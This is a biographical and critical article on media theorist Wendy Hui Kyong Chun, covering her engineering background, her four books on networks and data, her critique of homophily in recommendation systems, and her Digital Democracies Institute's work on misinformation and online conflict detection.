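# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun: career, books and the Digital Democracies Institute

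## From engineering at Waterloo to media studies at Brown

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (born 1969) is a Canadian media theorist at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia. She holds the Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Critical Algorithmic Studies, a seven-year federal post for researchers whose peers regard them as world leaders. The university announced the appointment on 13 May 2026 in the SFU News article *SFU’s Canada Research Chairs to advance study of stem cells, immune function*. Many profiles still give her previous title, Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media, which belonged to a non-renewable federal programme for bringing researchers to Canada from abroad. Chun founded SFU's Digital Democracies Institute and has written four books on computers, networks and data. She began as an engineer, and she says her research started from the word "control", which engineers and social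 theorists use with different meanings.

### Systems design engineering at Waterloo

Chun traces the two halves of her career to a bicycle and a library card. Her parents worked constantly after they came to Canada and gave her both to keep her busy, she recalled in SFU News' *SFU celebrates arrival of new media expert and Canada 150 Research Chair*. She learned to love machines from the bicycle. She enrolled in systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, which involves modelling and designing whole systems, including their feedback and control.

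A thermostat is an example of feedback in this sense. A sensor measures a room's temperature, the thermostat compares it with a target, and the heater responds to the difference, which engineers call the error. The heat changes the room's temperature, and the loop repeats with a new reading.

Suppose a room's target temperature is 20°C and the air outside is at 0°C. The room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the heater adds 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree the room is below the target. The two rates are equal at 18°C, where the room gains and loses 1.8 degrees an hour, so the temperature holds steady two degrees below the target. Doubling the heater's response brings the room up to about 18.9°C, but a strong response with a slow sensor makes the temperature overshoot and swing, because the heater keeps acting on outdated readings. Better designs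 remove the remaining gap, but they also work by measuring how far the system is from its target. Engineers treat control as a matter of degree and have to plan for its failures.

Accounts of Chun's Waterloo degree differ on two points. The first is the type of degree, which was a BASc, although some online biographies list a BS. Chun's CV, last updated in January 2012 and hosted by Brown University, lists a "B.A.Sc., Systems Design Engineering and English", with first class honours, in 1992. The American Academy in Berlin also lists a BASc, and Chun called it that in a 2026 Simon Fraser University interview, *From the Ivy League to SFU*, where she mentioned only the engineering.

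It is less clear whether English was a full major. Chun told SFU News that she took a "double major". Her CV is consistent with that, but a graduate who had taken English as a lesser option alongside an engineering degree might well write the same line. Dixit (2023), a student at Waterloo's Critical Media Lab, wrote in *Event Recap* only that Chun studied both subjects. A Waterloo transcript would settle the question.

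### December 1989

In December 1989, when Chun was in her second year at Waterloo, a gunman walked into an engineering classroom at École Polytechnique in Montreal, separated the women from the men and began shooting the women. He killed 14 women in the attack, which Canadians know as the Montreal Massacre.

In an interview with the communication scholar Moya Bailey for the podcast Digital Alchemy, Chun described how the news reached her. The next day, as she was sitting down to write her physical systems exam, male students behind her were asking each other whether they had heard about the women in Montreal. Chun did not think such a thing could happen. She told them to shut up and wrote the exam.

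When she understood that it was true, she could also see the discrimination around her, which she had been "actively always trying to unsee." She told Bailey that outsiders could easily see how male-dominated engineering was, while a student inside it had a stake in believing that the class stood together. Nothing in her engineering courses helped her deal with the discrimination she now saw.

Chun's accounts of what came next do not quite match. In 2018 she said in University Affairs' *Government reveals list of Canada 150 Research Chairholders* that she really started taking humanities courses only after the massacre. According to the Guggenheim Foundation's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, a profile from her time as a fellow, she had intended from the start of her degree to study English literature, and the killings made the plan more concrete. The podcast interview reconciles the two accounts.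 Chun had always wanted to study both subjects, and the massacre made her feel that the same could happen to her, so she should study both now.

At a Waterloo event in 2022, a questioner asked what a student intern should do about something that seemed wrong. Communitech's *How to build more trust into data technology* reports that Chun answered with a story from her own internship at a modem-maker in Ottawa, where someone gave her a misogynistic mnemonic for remembering the steps of assembly. She said nothing at the time. Communitech describes that moment as key to her turn to the humanities, which makes the usual story of a single turning point seem a little too simple.

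Chun first thought of the humanities as an escape, a view she told Bailey was completely naive. She said that going from Waterloo to Princeton taught her about discrimination, though perhaps not in the way she had meant to learn about it. The parts of the humanities that already took on such questions did give her a way to see the problem and address it.

Her publications support this account, showing that she was already working on the massacre in her twenties. In April 1995, as a graduate student, Chun gave a conference paper in Boston titled "Don't Call Me a Feminist", on women, generations, engineering and the massacre. Later that year, a Princeton journal published her article on bearing witness to the killings, and a much longer version, "Unbearable Witness", appeared in the feminist journal *differences* in 1999. The interviews in which she calls the massacre a turning point date from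 2018 and after, when a new appointment gave her a reason to tell her life story.

### Two meanings of control

Literary theory attracted Chun partly because it seemed to resemble the theory of complex systems, but engineering and the humanities used the words "control", "freedom" and "information" differently. She told Bailey that her background was in control systems, while people she met in the humanities wrote about a "control society".

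The phrase comes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who was building on Michel Foucault. Foucault had described a disciplinary society, which emerged in the eighteenth century and shaped people by enclosing and observing them. His model was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards in a central tower could see every inmate but no inmate could tell when a guard was looking, so inmates would police themselves. Deleuze thought this arrangement was giving way to a looser one, in which power works by continual adjustment and computer passwords replace locked doors. Schooling turns into lifelong training with constant assessment, and new prison techniques allow inmates more freedom of movement but track them more closely.

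The two senses of control look alike because a thermostat also works by continual adjustment. But an engineer asks whether a system reaches its target and how badly it misses, while Deleuze asks who has power over whom. In her first book, *Control and Freedom*, Chun (2006) calls his reading persuasive but objects that he accepts "propaganda as technological reality" and confuses what is possible with what is probable. A theorist who assumes that control systems work as advertised credits them with power they do not yet have. Chun points out that the Internet's protocols are instead designed on the assumption that the network will sometimes fail.

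A defender of Deleuze could reply that he was describing a form of social power, and that an electronic tag changes a prisoner's life even if it sometimes fails. That seems right, but Chun's objection applies more narrowly, to arguments that infer what a technology does from what it could do. Computers can copy and store messages, but concluding from this that total surveillance exists ignores crashes, lost files and the volume of data that nobody reads.

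"Freedom" and "information" both have technical meanings that differ from their everyday ones. In mechanics, a degree of freedom is one independent way an object can move, and it has nothing to do with rights. Chun notes that information is technically a measure of the freedom within a system, which makes the hackers' slogan that information should be free sound odd.

Chun wanted to do more than correct the theorists. She told Bailey that fields had been "mistranslating ideas in really fruitful ways", and she set out to learn why the parallels seemed plausible as well as why they failed. In *Control and Freedom*, a short piece about the book for the website Rorotoko, Chun (2009) still listed the difference between technological and social control among the things that readers of the Internet needed to understand.

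### Princeton

Chun left for Princeton in 1992 to take a doctorate in English. In two interviews, she gave the same reason: people had told her that anyone who wanted to be a professor in Canada had to leave the country first. She told University Affairs that she went "reluctantly". Both interviews were part of the publicity for a programme meant to bring scholars home. Her story suited that publicity, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

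One of the earliest talks in her CV, from October 1993, treats Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a seventeenth-century book of observations through the microscope, as a travel narrative. By April 1995 she was speaking on "The Extropians: Sex in the Age of Fiber Optics", about a movement of futurists who hoped to use technology to overcome the body's limits. She took her master's degree in 1994 and was a lecturer in English and in the writing programme at Princeton for parts of 1996 to 1998.

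Chun received her PhD in 1999, as Institute for Advanced Study's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* confirms. Neither that record nor her CV gives the dissertation's title. The best clue is a biography from her first years at Brown, University of Washington's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, which lists a manuscript of hers called *Sexuality in the Age of Fiber Optics*. The title is close to that of the 1995 talk, and Chun lectured under it at five universities in the winter of 2000–01. Elsewhere in the Rorotoko piece, Chun (2009) recalled that the book began with the question of why sex and sexuality dominate descriptions of networks. The dissertation was probably an early form of that project, and the manuscript may be the dissertation itself, but no record here proves either.

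### Brown, 1999–2018

Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island, hired Chun as an assistant professor in July 1999. According to her CV, she became an associate professor in July 2005, a full professor in July 2010 and department chair in July 2012. She was on leave from the post in 2013–14, as On the Image's *Wendy Chun* noted at the time. The Guggenheim profile still lists her as chair.

Her department, Modern Culture and Media, studied film, digital media and other parts of modern culture through critical theory, a body of writing on how power works in culture that includes work by Foucault and Deleuze. It also hired people to teach film and digital production. Chun's courses included "Global Cyberpunk", "Publicity and Surveillance", "Race as Archive" and "Derrida and Telecommunications". Chun, a new assistant professor with an engineering degree, also served as the department's computer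 consultant for slightly more than her first year, and then chaired its committee on digital media.

Two labels for this kind of work recur in her career. *New media* is the scholarly term for computer-based and networked media. Chun uses the term but also questions it, as in "Did Someone Say New Media?", her opening chapter in *New Media, Old Media* (2006), a reader she edited with Thomas Keenan. *Software studies* treats software as a cultural and political object as well as a technical one. A scholar in the field might ask how a program's code runs, who wrote it and what its design assumes about its users. Chun joined a workshop on the subject in Rotterdam in February 2006 and wrote the chapter on "Programmability" for Matthew Fuller's collection *Software Studies* (2008).

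Of her courses, Chun talks most about "Digital Media", a large lecture course that drew students from engineering to the arts. Her CV lists it in autumn 2005 and spring 2008, and she may have taught it again after the CV ends. She told Bailey that each time, a group of computer science students about to graduate found the material absorbing and were terrified. They were leaving for Silicon Valley and did not know how to keep their political commitments there. Chun did not think one course could solve this, and wanted universities to support such students during their degrees and afterwards.

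While teaching at Brown, Chun came up with one of her best-known phrases, calling new media "wonderfully creepy" to show students that its promise and threat come together. In the Cogut Institute for the Humanities' *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, she gave the example of a laptop's wireless card, which picks up the neighbours' data along with its owner's and discards whatever is addressed to someone else. A card that received nothing from outside would be private but useless. The example holds best for wireless and older wired networks. On newer wired networks, a switch sends most traffic only to the intended machine, and Chun had acknowledged in 2006 that how much traffic a machine can pick up depends on the network's layout.

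For a planned initiative on big data, Brown brought Chun together with the head of computer science and a biostatistician who worked on AIDS. It was an early attempt at the kind of collaboration that later became her main work. The three began by asking why they were there. The biostatistician described being able to show that almost any correlation existed and still not knowing what was true. Chun replied that even a true finding may not move anyone to act, citing climate change. They decided to work on that problem, which none of them could solve alone.

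Chun held several visiting posts during these years. She was in Harvard's history of science department in 2006–07, first as a visiting scholar and then as a visiting associate professor, and later taught "Race as Archive" there. The Guggenheim Foundation also lists visiting positions at Leuphana University in Germany, New York University, the University of Oregon and the Copenhagen Business School. In 2018, after 19 years at Brown, she left for SFU. According to Price Lab's *Episode 2*, she spent that autumn as a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Media at Risk, and her title already included the Canadian chair.

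## Four books on computers, networks and data

Chun wrote three of her four books at Brown and published the fourth after she moved to Simon Fraser. The early books are about how people imagine computers and the Internet, and the last is about software that sorts people by what they like. Furiasse (2022), in *The Banality of Big Data*, sees all four as concerned with a contradiction central to each new technology.

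### Control, software and habit

In *Control and Freedom* (2006), Chun asks how the Internet, a network built from control technologies, came to be sold as a technology of freedom. She argues that people had begun to confuse freedom with control, and that this weakened the Internet's democratic promise. Her cases include the American court battles over online pornography. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online, and a year later the Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions. The judges valued the Internet as a place where anyone could speak, but their case for free speech also relied on the expectation that parents would soon have a better means of control, software to block what their children saw.

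Chun reads such decisions alongside hardware specifications and cyberpunk novels. The scholar Seb Franklin has traced this mixture of critical theory and close technical reading to her engineering training.

*Programmed Visions* (2011) is about software and why the computer became a metaphor for so much else. Chun's answer is "programmability", roughly the belief that whoever has the right instructions can determine what happens next. New products keep renewing that belief as old ones become obsolete. One of her examples is ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s. Women did much of the programming, under mostly male managers, and worked directly with the hardware. Later layers of code let programmers ignore the hardware, companies could then sell software as a product in its own right, and the women's work came to be overlooked.

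Casey Gollan, reviewing the book for the digital art organisation Rhizome, highlighted its broadest claim, that the logic of computers now extends to government and economics. The ENIAC story shows how people forgot the labour behind software, but it is not enough to establish that claim. The part about government also needs evidence that officials acted differently because of computers.

When *Updating to Remain the Same* came out in 2016, computers no longer seemed new. Chun argues that media "matter most when they seem not to matter at all", because people then use them out of habit. In her review, Zara Dinnen divides the book into a part on the networks people imagine and a part on the "YOUs" who make up those networks. Chun uses the double meaning of "you", which can be one person or many, to describe how a website addresses its user as an individual but predicts that user's behaviour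 from the behaviour of others.

One of the examples in *Updating* is a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a dog at a computer says that on the Internet nobody knows you're a dog. Chun reprinted a parody of it. Early enthusiasts hoped that anonymity would end prejudice, since people can't discriminate against a trait they can't see. Alexander Galloway writes in *Big Bro*, a review of Chun's next book, that *Updating* thoroughly critiqued this hope and that liberals still defend it.

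Anna Watkins Fisher joined Chun and Keenan as an editor for the second edition of *New Media, Old Media*. *Pattern Discrimination* (2018), which Chun wrote with Clemens Apprich, Florian Cramer and Hito Steyerl, contains an early version of her fourth book's argument about similarity.

### Polarization as a goal

In *Discriminating Data*, Chun (2021) argues that polarization is a goal of big data and of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from past examples. People who worry about social media often treat polarization instead as a fault that better engineering could remove. Chun and Solomun (2023) explain the first step of her reasoning in the interview *Polarization as the Technological Goal*. Most platforms have too little information about any one person to predict what that person wants, so a recommendation engine, the software that predicts what or whom a user will like,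 uses the behaviour of people it classes as similar.

The engine works best when it can divide users into clusters with distinct tastes. Chun told the Cogut Institute for the Humanities that liking Harry Potter is not very informative, because so many people do, while liking *Napoleon Dynamite* puts a viewer in a smaller category. Such clusters often correlate with race or sex even if the software records neither. Chun uses "hopeful ignorance" to describe the belief that leaving race out of a program keeps it from discriminating.

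The clusters are based on an assumption of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Heterophily is the opposite, the tendency of dissimilar people to form ties. In an invented example of a rule based on similarity, Ana, Ben and Cal belong to one group and Dee, Eli and Fay to another, but the software records only their likes.

| User | Group | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | jazz, hiking, chess |
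| Ben | 1 | jazz, hiking, films |
| Cal | 1 | jazz, hiking, baking |
| Dee | 2 | football, baking, chess |
| Eli | 2 | football, baking, films |
| Fay | 2 | football, baking, poetry |

The network starts with four ties: Ana–Ben, Dee–Eli, Ana–Dee and Cal–Fay. Two of the four (50 per cent) cross between the groups. The engine then suggests a tie to every unconnected pair with at least two likes in common. These pairs are Ana–Cal, Ben–Cal, Dee–Fay and Eli–Fay, all within a group. If everyone accepts, the original four ties remain, but only two of the eight ties (25 per cent) now cross between the groups.

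If the engineers had asked for only one shared like, the engine would also have suggested Ben–Eli, Cal–Dee and Cal–Eli. Five of eleven ties, about 45 per cent, would then cross. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *Homophily* about what they call a network's tolerance. An integrated network can become segregated if its tolerance for ties between people of different values is low.

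Whether this makes polarization a "goal" depends on how strictly one defines the word. The hypothetical engine is designed to match likes, and separation is a predictable by-product. Chun gives good reasons to think that platforms need clusters, but not that anyone at a company wanted people in different clusters to hate each other.

Chun explains the hatred by analogy with iron filings around a magnet. Filings at the same pole repel each other, but a stronger attraction to the opposite pole holds them together. In the same way, she argues, people who cannot stand each other form a group around something they all hate. She also cites the whistleblower Frances Haugen's testimony about what happened when Facebook devoted people's feeds to friends and family. By Chun's account, the feed became more toxic. That casts doubt on the idea that similarity is comforting, but it does not show that a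 shared enemy was the cause.

### Correlation and eugenics

The software finds its clusters using correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. To calculate it, a statistician multiplies each person's distances from the average on the two quantities, averages the products and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each quantity. The result ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means no straight-line relationship.

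Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed correlation in Britain in the late nineteenth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. Galloway quotes Chun's statement that British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Her claim about correlation is well supported, but Adrien-Marie Legendre had published least squares, the usual way of fitting the line, in 1805 for work on the orbits of comets. Galloway goes too far in also crediting the eugenicists with homophily, a word that comes from American sociology in the 1950s.

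Chun argues that the eugenicists' way of reasoning survived along with their arithmetic. They looked for what stayed the same between generations and used it to plan the next one, much as a predictive program looks for what stayed the same in old records and uses it to make decisions about new people. This is a better argument than guilt by association, because a bad origin does not make a method wrong. Two columns of numbers give the same correlation coefficient whatever Pearson hoped to do with it, and statisticians can teach the history and keep using the tool, as Ralph does in *Eugenics and statistics*, for a course on biological statistics.

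The usual test of such a program makes this worse. Engineers check its predictions against past records that they left out of its training. If those records come from racist decisions, a program scores well by repeating those decisions, and a fairer one looks inaccurate.

Clayton (2024) connects the past to the present differently in the Los Angeles Review of Books essay *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*. He argues that the founders of statistics deliberately made correlation easy to mistake for causation, and used it to draw causal conclusions from observational data. On this view, the lesson of the history is to avoid one particular inference, which a careful researcher can do.

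*Pattern Discrimination* discusses the Chicago police's "heat list" of people thought likely to kill or be killed, which was based on their social ties and personal histories. The list did not use race openly, but Chun says its neighbourhood-based method discriminated by race in effect. An evaluation found that the list did not reduce homicides, but that people on it were 2.88 times as likely as matched counterparts to be arrested for a shooting. Chun sees this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is plausible, since police could use the list to decide where to look, though the people on it may also have differed in risk in ways the matching missed.

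Chun still sees a use for correlation. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "woman". She would rather have used the program as evidence of how the company had hired, much as people use a climate model to see a future they should prevent. A court weighing that evidence would also need to know who had applied. But her proposal makes sense only if the correlations in the program are real, so she is objecting to how people use them.

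### The housing study that named homophily

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship. The essay drew on a Columbia University study of two housing projects, and its part about values came from the one code-named Hilltown. Hilltown was Addison Terrace, a low-rent public project in Pittsburgh that opened in 1940. About half the residents were Black and half were white, and most had never had an indoor bathroom or hot water at home before. *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) describes a "checkerboard" plan that kept the races in separate buildings and, in one building, on separate floors.

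Interviewers asked a member of almost every household more than 100 questions in four-hour sessions. The 1954 analysis of values used three: who the resident's three closest friends were, whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether they got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton called people who answered yes to both questions about race "liberals" and those who answered no to both "illiberals". "Ambivalents" opposed mixed projects but said that Black and white residents got along in this one.

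Almost everyone's closest friends were of their own race. Lazarsfeld and Merton suspected that shared values explained such patterns, so they compared the number of friendships they observed with the number they would expect if views made no difference. White liberals chose other liberals 43 per cent more often than expected and white illiberals chose other illiberals 30 per cent more often, while ambivalents showed no preference.

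This analysis left out every Black resident. A footnote explained that too few of them were illiberal or ambivalent to allow a comparison. The difficulty was real: Kurgan and colleagues report that 88 per cent of Black residents gave liberal answers, compared with 34 per cent of white residents. (Chun's own 2018 chapter says that the researchers classed all the Black residents as liberal, which the later figures correct.)

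Chun and her co-authors found the absolute numbers in Merton's papers at Columbia. The 1954 essay had promised them for a later report that never appeared. The 30 per cent excess among illiberals came from 12 friendships where the researchers expected nine. In the unpublished report, Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda warned that such counts, all under 15, were too small for reliable estimates. Among Black residents, the archive records 28 liberal–ambivalent friendships and 22 ambivalent–liberal ones. The footnote's standard should therefore have excluded the white illiberals as well.

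The warning about small counts does not cover friendships between white liberals, so it does not undermine the 43 per cent figure. Chun also overstates the case a little when she says on Digital Alchemy that the researchers removed the white ambivalents, the largest white category. The essay did report on them, but Lazarsfeld then built a general model in which ambivalence was only a passing stage and people had to settle on one side or the other.

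Merton's team was more careful than many of the people who later cited the essay. The unpublished report calls homophily "not a fixed tendency" and ties it to particular social conditions. Even the 1954 essay calls the old question about birds of a feather "egregiously misleading". Kurgan and colleagues counted 1,777 academic papers on homophily since then. The number rose sharply in the late 2000s, by which time network scientists largely treated the finding as a starting assumption.

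### Indifference as a form of connection

Hardly anyone at Addison Terrace had a close friend of another race, and Albrecht and her co-authors suggest that it was indifference that let residents live as neighbours. They write the word "in/difference" to bring out the sense of living in difference. Of 357 white residents, 280 said that the races got along pretty well. When asked how living with the other race compared with their expectations, 77 per cent of all respondents said they had adjusted, found it tolerable, could not say how they felt or had never thought about it.

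On Digital Alchemy, Chun said that Black residents supported mixed housing because they were being offered housing equal to white people's for the first time. She paraphrased their attitude to their white neighbours as "You're here, that's fine."

A diagram of close friendships leaves such relations blank and omits much else. Residents named 1,935 friends, more than half of whom lived outside the project, but the researchers analysed only about 650 of the friendships and did not count spouses. Women made up three-quarters of the friendships in the analysis. They met their friends most often in their own buildings, and next most often in the shared laundries. Chun concludes that the gaps in a network are full of people. In *The Space between Us*, Chun extends the idea to the American camps that held Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

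The evidence for indifference is weaker than the evidence against the 1954 essay. The cards showing who was friends with whom are lost, so Albrecht and colleagues drew their networks by assigning friendships at random. The drawings show how much the original analysis excluded, but not whether indifferent people held the community together. The researchers also count an answer that race relations were "about the same" as a sign of indifference, but a resident who thought they had always been bad could have given the same answer. They call their work speculation and ask whether Black residents felt free to tell the interviewers what they thought.

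### Objections to the argument

A network scientist could reply that researchers have measured homophily many times. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg, in their textbook, call it a "pervasive fact" that social ties tend to link similar people. Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook distinguish two kinds of homophily in the review article that Chun criticises most. Baseline homophily comes from who is available to meet. In an office where nine people in ten are white, for example, friendships made at random will mostly be with white people. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that. The housing plan at Addison Terrace limited who lived next door, so some of the racial pattern there may have been baseline homophily.

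A test of homophily can also fail to find it. In *Connections Beyond Data*, Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2024) showed each of 450 people a chart that highlighted mass-shooting victims of one race. They expected stronger reactions from viewers of the same race but found no significant difference. The experiment tested feelings about a chart, and a larger sample might detect a small effect, but they tested homophily as a hypothesis that could fail. By contrast, Gwilym Pryce's research on Glasgow found that religion mattered a good deal in the housing market.

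Homophily is a regularity in some places, but it becomes a designer's assumption when software uses it to propose new ties. The example of the six invented users depended on both, because their likes followed group lines and an engineer chose to require two of them. Chun is most convincing when she criticises how homophily is explained. McPherson and his co-authors list geography, family and organisations among the causes of homophily, but not racism or discrimination. In The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, she says the concept turns hatred into a form of love, which people show by fleeing when others arrive.

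Reviewers have mostly challenged Chun on power and politics. Beer (2021), in *Book Review*, admires *Discriminating Data* but is puzzled by "reverse hegemony", Chun's term for majorities built from angry minorities who share only an opposition to the mainstream. The rest of the book places power in established structures, and Beer could not tell whether reverse hegemony results from those structures or helps them work. Chun's 2023 interview, though not a reply to Beer, suggests the former. In her account, platforms create clusters of people, which political campaigners can then join into a majority.

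Galloway's objection is harder to answer. He says that Chun condemns technology companies both for ignoring difference and for sorting people by it, then relies on a good kind of difference to oppose them without a clear way to tell it from the bad kind. He also thinks she leans on the old story of outsiders who defy the norm, even though she shows how companies profit from it. Her work on indifference partly answers this, because a neighbour who leaves others alone is not rebelling. She also distinguishes homophily, which reduces everything to individual choice, from community, which takes effort and shared infrastructure. Neither argument gives Galloway a way to tell good difference from bad, because a segregated suburb also takes effort and infrastructure, and its residents may call it a community.

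Furiasse accepts the parallel with eugenics but doubts that critical awareness will be enough. She asks whether executives would examine their assumptions more closely if they were morally responsible for the results of their data systems. *Discriminating Data* focuses more on how to question such systems than on who should be responsible for them, which is closer to the subject of Chun's later work on public policy.

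## The Simon Fraser chairs and the Digital Democracies Institute

Chun was still writing *Discriminating Data* when the Canadian government funded a research chair for her to look for alternatives to the systems she was criticising. She moved to Simon Fraser University to take up the chair and used the money to start a research group on online conflict, false stories and the design of networks.

### The Canada 150 chair

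The Canadian government set up the Canada 150 Research Chairs for the country's 150th anniversary and put $117.6 million into them. Kirsty Duncan, the science minister, announced Chun's chair on 29 March 2018. University Affairs reported that each holder would receive either $350,000 or $1 million a year for seven years and could not renew. Chun received the smaller amount, $2.45 million in total, as did every other holder in the social sciences and humanities listed in the program's *Canada 150 Research Chairholders*. The million-dollar chairs went to fields such as materials science and cosmology.

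Chun began work at SFU in January 2019, and Deneault (2019), in *SFU welcomes Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media, Wendy Chun*, describes a reception for her on the 17th. The exact dates of her term are unclear. She was already using the title at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2018, so the appointment may have formally started before she moved. Seven years from January 2019 would end around the end of 2025, the year the federal programme was due to finish. SFU was still using the title in February 2026, perhaps because she did not yet have a new one.

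In 2018 she told University Affairs that she came back to Canada because she wanted to live in a country committed to public education and to teach "students who are more like me." She repeated the point to Simon Fraser University in 2026, adding that Zoë Druick of the School of Communication had approached her, that Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities offers money that scholars in those fields can't get in the United States, and that the mountains were also a draw.

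Chun gave a more political reason when she talked to Sonja Solomun in 2023. She said that people were using the same "playbook" to amplify divisions around the world, and that Canada was vulnerable because Canadians get so much of their news and entertainment from the United States. That concern explains why she founded an institute on polarization better than it explains why she wanted a Canadian job.

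### From group to institute

Sources date the Digital Democracies Institute to 2018, 2019 or 2020, but it began as the Digital Democracies Group in January 2019 and became an institute in 2020. The 2018 date can be explained by Simon Fraser University's *New SFU Canada 150 Chair to focus on building digital democracy* (2018), a press release from the day of the announcement, in which Chun described what a future group would do. In August 2020 she applied to turn the group into a research institute with a five-year term, and the motion went to the university's Senate on 15 September. Her application is included in Simon Fraser University's *Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute* (2020). The term would have ended in 2025, but Chun was still head of the institute in February 2026, so SFU presumably extended it.

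Chun argued in the application that specialists in different disciplines communicated too little, so they could repeat each other's work on misinformation and abuse. She wrote that they also lacked a common vocabulary, which made it harder to develop shared theories and solutions. She listed 23 SFU researchers, 21 from other institutions and 19 partner organisations. One partner, a division of Intel, had agreed to take students as interns.

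She also reported that the group had raised $3.669 million. The grants itemised in the application total about $2.05 million, including $725,000 for laboratory space and a social media research network, and about $503,000 from a joint British and Canadian programme on AI. The difference may come from the chair, since the list includes only $545,000 of the chair's $2.45 million. Another $25,000, recorded in the Government of Canada's *Connection Grants*, supported events and outreach in 2019. It probably helped pay for the group's first conference that May, which sold out.

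### Why people trust false stories

When she arrived, Chun told SFU News that the group would start with three projects, on disinformation, new network structures and abusive language. The disinformation project became Beyond Verification. Chun thinks fact-checking is important but not enough. Corrections often reach different people than the original story did, and sometimes revive interest in it. People also pass on stories because they find them funny or compelling, whether or not they are true. Chun wanted to know what makes a story feel authentic.

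Ketter reported in *Digital Democracies Institute receives grant to combat fake news*, an article in SFU's student newspaper, The Peak, that the work was at an early stage in October 2020. The partners were Goodly Labs, an American non-profit, and the Infoscape Lab at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto. Amy Harris, the institute's coordinator, expected the project to take three to five years and said that the team planned to create legislation afterwards, presumably meaning proposals for it.

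In 2023 Chun told Solomun about a study of news stories on anti-Asian racism during the pandemic by three of the institute's researchers, Prem Sylvester, Sage Hughes and Matthew Canute. They found that the writers, besides presenting facts, drew boundaries around who was "authentically" Canadian or Asian Canadian, and so sought out a particular audience. To learn why readers believe such stories, the researchers would also have to study readers, for instance by giving them versions of a story with the same facts but different appeals to identity.

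### Networks that do not depend on similarity

For the second project, Chun planned to build prototype networks that would connect people through difference, weaker similarities or mutual indifference. The main publication from this line of work is a historical article from 2021, in which Albrecht and colleagues revisited the housing study behind the word "homophily".

There is no sign that the institute built an alternative recommender and tested it with users. Neither *Using big data to solve big problems*, a Canada 150 Research Chairs Program profile that covers the institute's main projects, nor SFU's 2026 interview with Chun mentions one.

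A simple version would be easy to program. In the earlier example of six users, an engineer could have the engine suggest ties only between people with exactly one like in common. It would propose Ben–Eli, Cal–Dee and Cal–Eli, and if everyone accepted, five of the seven ties (71 per cent) would cross between the groups. It would be harder to find out whether Ben and Eli would accept the suggestion and get on. Engineers could test this by randomly assigning users to the old rule or the new one, then comparing how many of the suggested ties lasted and how people treated each other. Until someone runs such a trial, Chun's case for heterophily as a design principle rests on her criticism of the existing systems.

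### Detecting conflict on Twitter

The third project, From Hate to Agonism, was about counterspeech, meaning replies that answer or defuse abuse without removing it. In 2018 Chun proposed algorithms to identify effective replies. She told the Senate in 2020 that an AI system to support counterspeech was under development and that the institute would release it as open source.

The project's 2023 paper, *Dimensions of Online Conflict* (Canute, Jin and colleagues), deals with the earlier step of finding the conflict. It starts from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's distinction between agonistic conflict, in which people fight over an issue but accept their opponents' right to speak, and antagonistic conflict, in which they treat opponents as enemies and try to silence them. Democracy needs agonistic conflict, so a moderator who removed every angry exchange would do harm. Chun is the paper's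 last author, and the team included computer scientists at the University of Sheffield.

The researchers searched Twitter for English replies about contentious subjects, such as vaccines, the Canadian truckers' convoy and the actor Will Smith's slap at the Oscars. Between January 2020 and December 2022 they collected 220,626 conversations of three to seven messages. Four students labelled 4,022 of them, with two students reading each one. They first decided whether the last message contained conflict, given what came before it. If it did, they recorded details such as the target of the conflict, whether it was between people in the conversation and whether the writer used sarcasm.

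Canute and colleagues measured agreement between the students with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two readers agreed about the presence of conflict in 3,577 conversations, or 89 per cent. Most of the conversations contained conflict, so two people who usually guessed "conflict" would often agree by chance. The published kappa of 0.65 implies chance agreement of about 68 per cent. Kappa was 0.90 for whether the target was an individual, but only 0.36 for sarcasm and 0.19 for metaphors and similar associations. The researchers discarded the 445 conversations on which the readers disagreed about conflict, and acknowledged that this could make the computer's task easier.

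They then trained several programs to detect conflict. The simplest used logistic regression, a statistical method that here gives each word or pair of words a weight. The more advanced ones included BERT, a Google language model that accounts for word order and context. All the conversations about President Biden's student loan plan contained conflict, but only 8 per cent of those about the metaverse did, so a program could do well just by recognising the subject. The researchers therefore repeated the tests after removing words such as "loans" and "metaverse".

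The F1 scores below are for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Information given to BERT | All words | Topic words removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last message only | 94.58 | 85.26 | 9.32 |
| All messages | 96.06 | 85.42 | 10.64 |
| All messages, with ratings for constructiveness and toxicity | 95.43 | 87.26 | 8.17 |
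| All messages, with number of participants | 92.83 | 89.36 | 3.47 |
| All messages, with whether people replied back and forth | 94.40 | 88.92 | 5.48 |

Canute and colleagues conclude that context makes the program less dependent on particular topics. The last two rows support this conclusion, because the number of participants and the pattern of replies slightly reduced BERT's accuracy on the original text but improved it once the topic words were removed.

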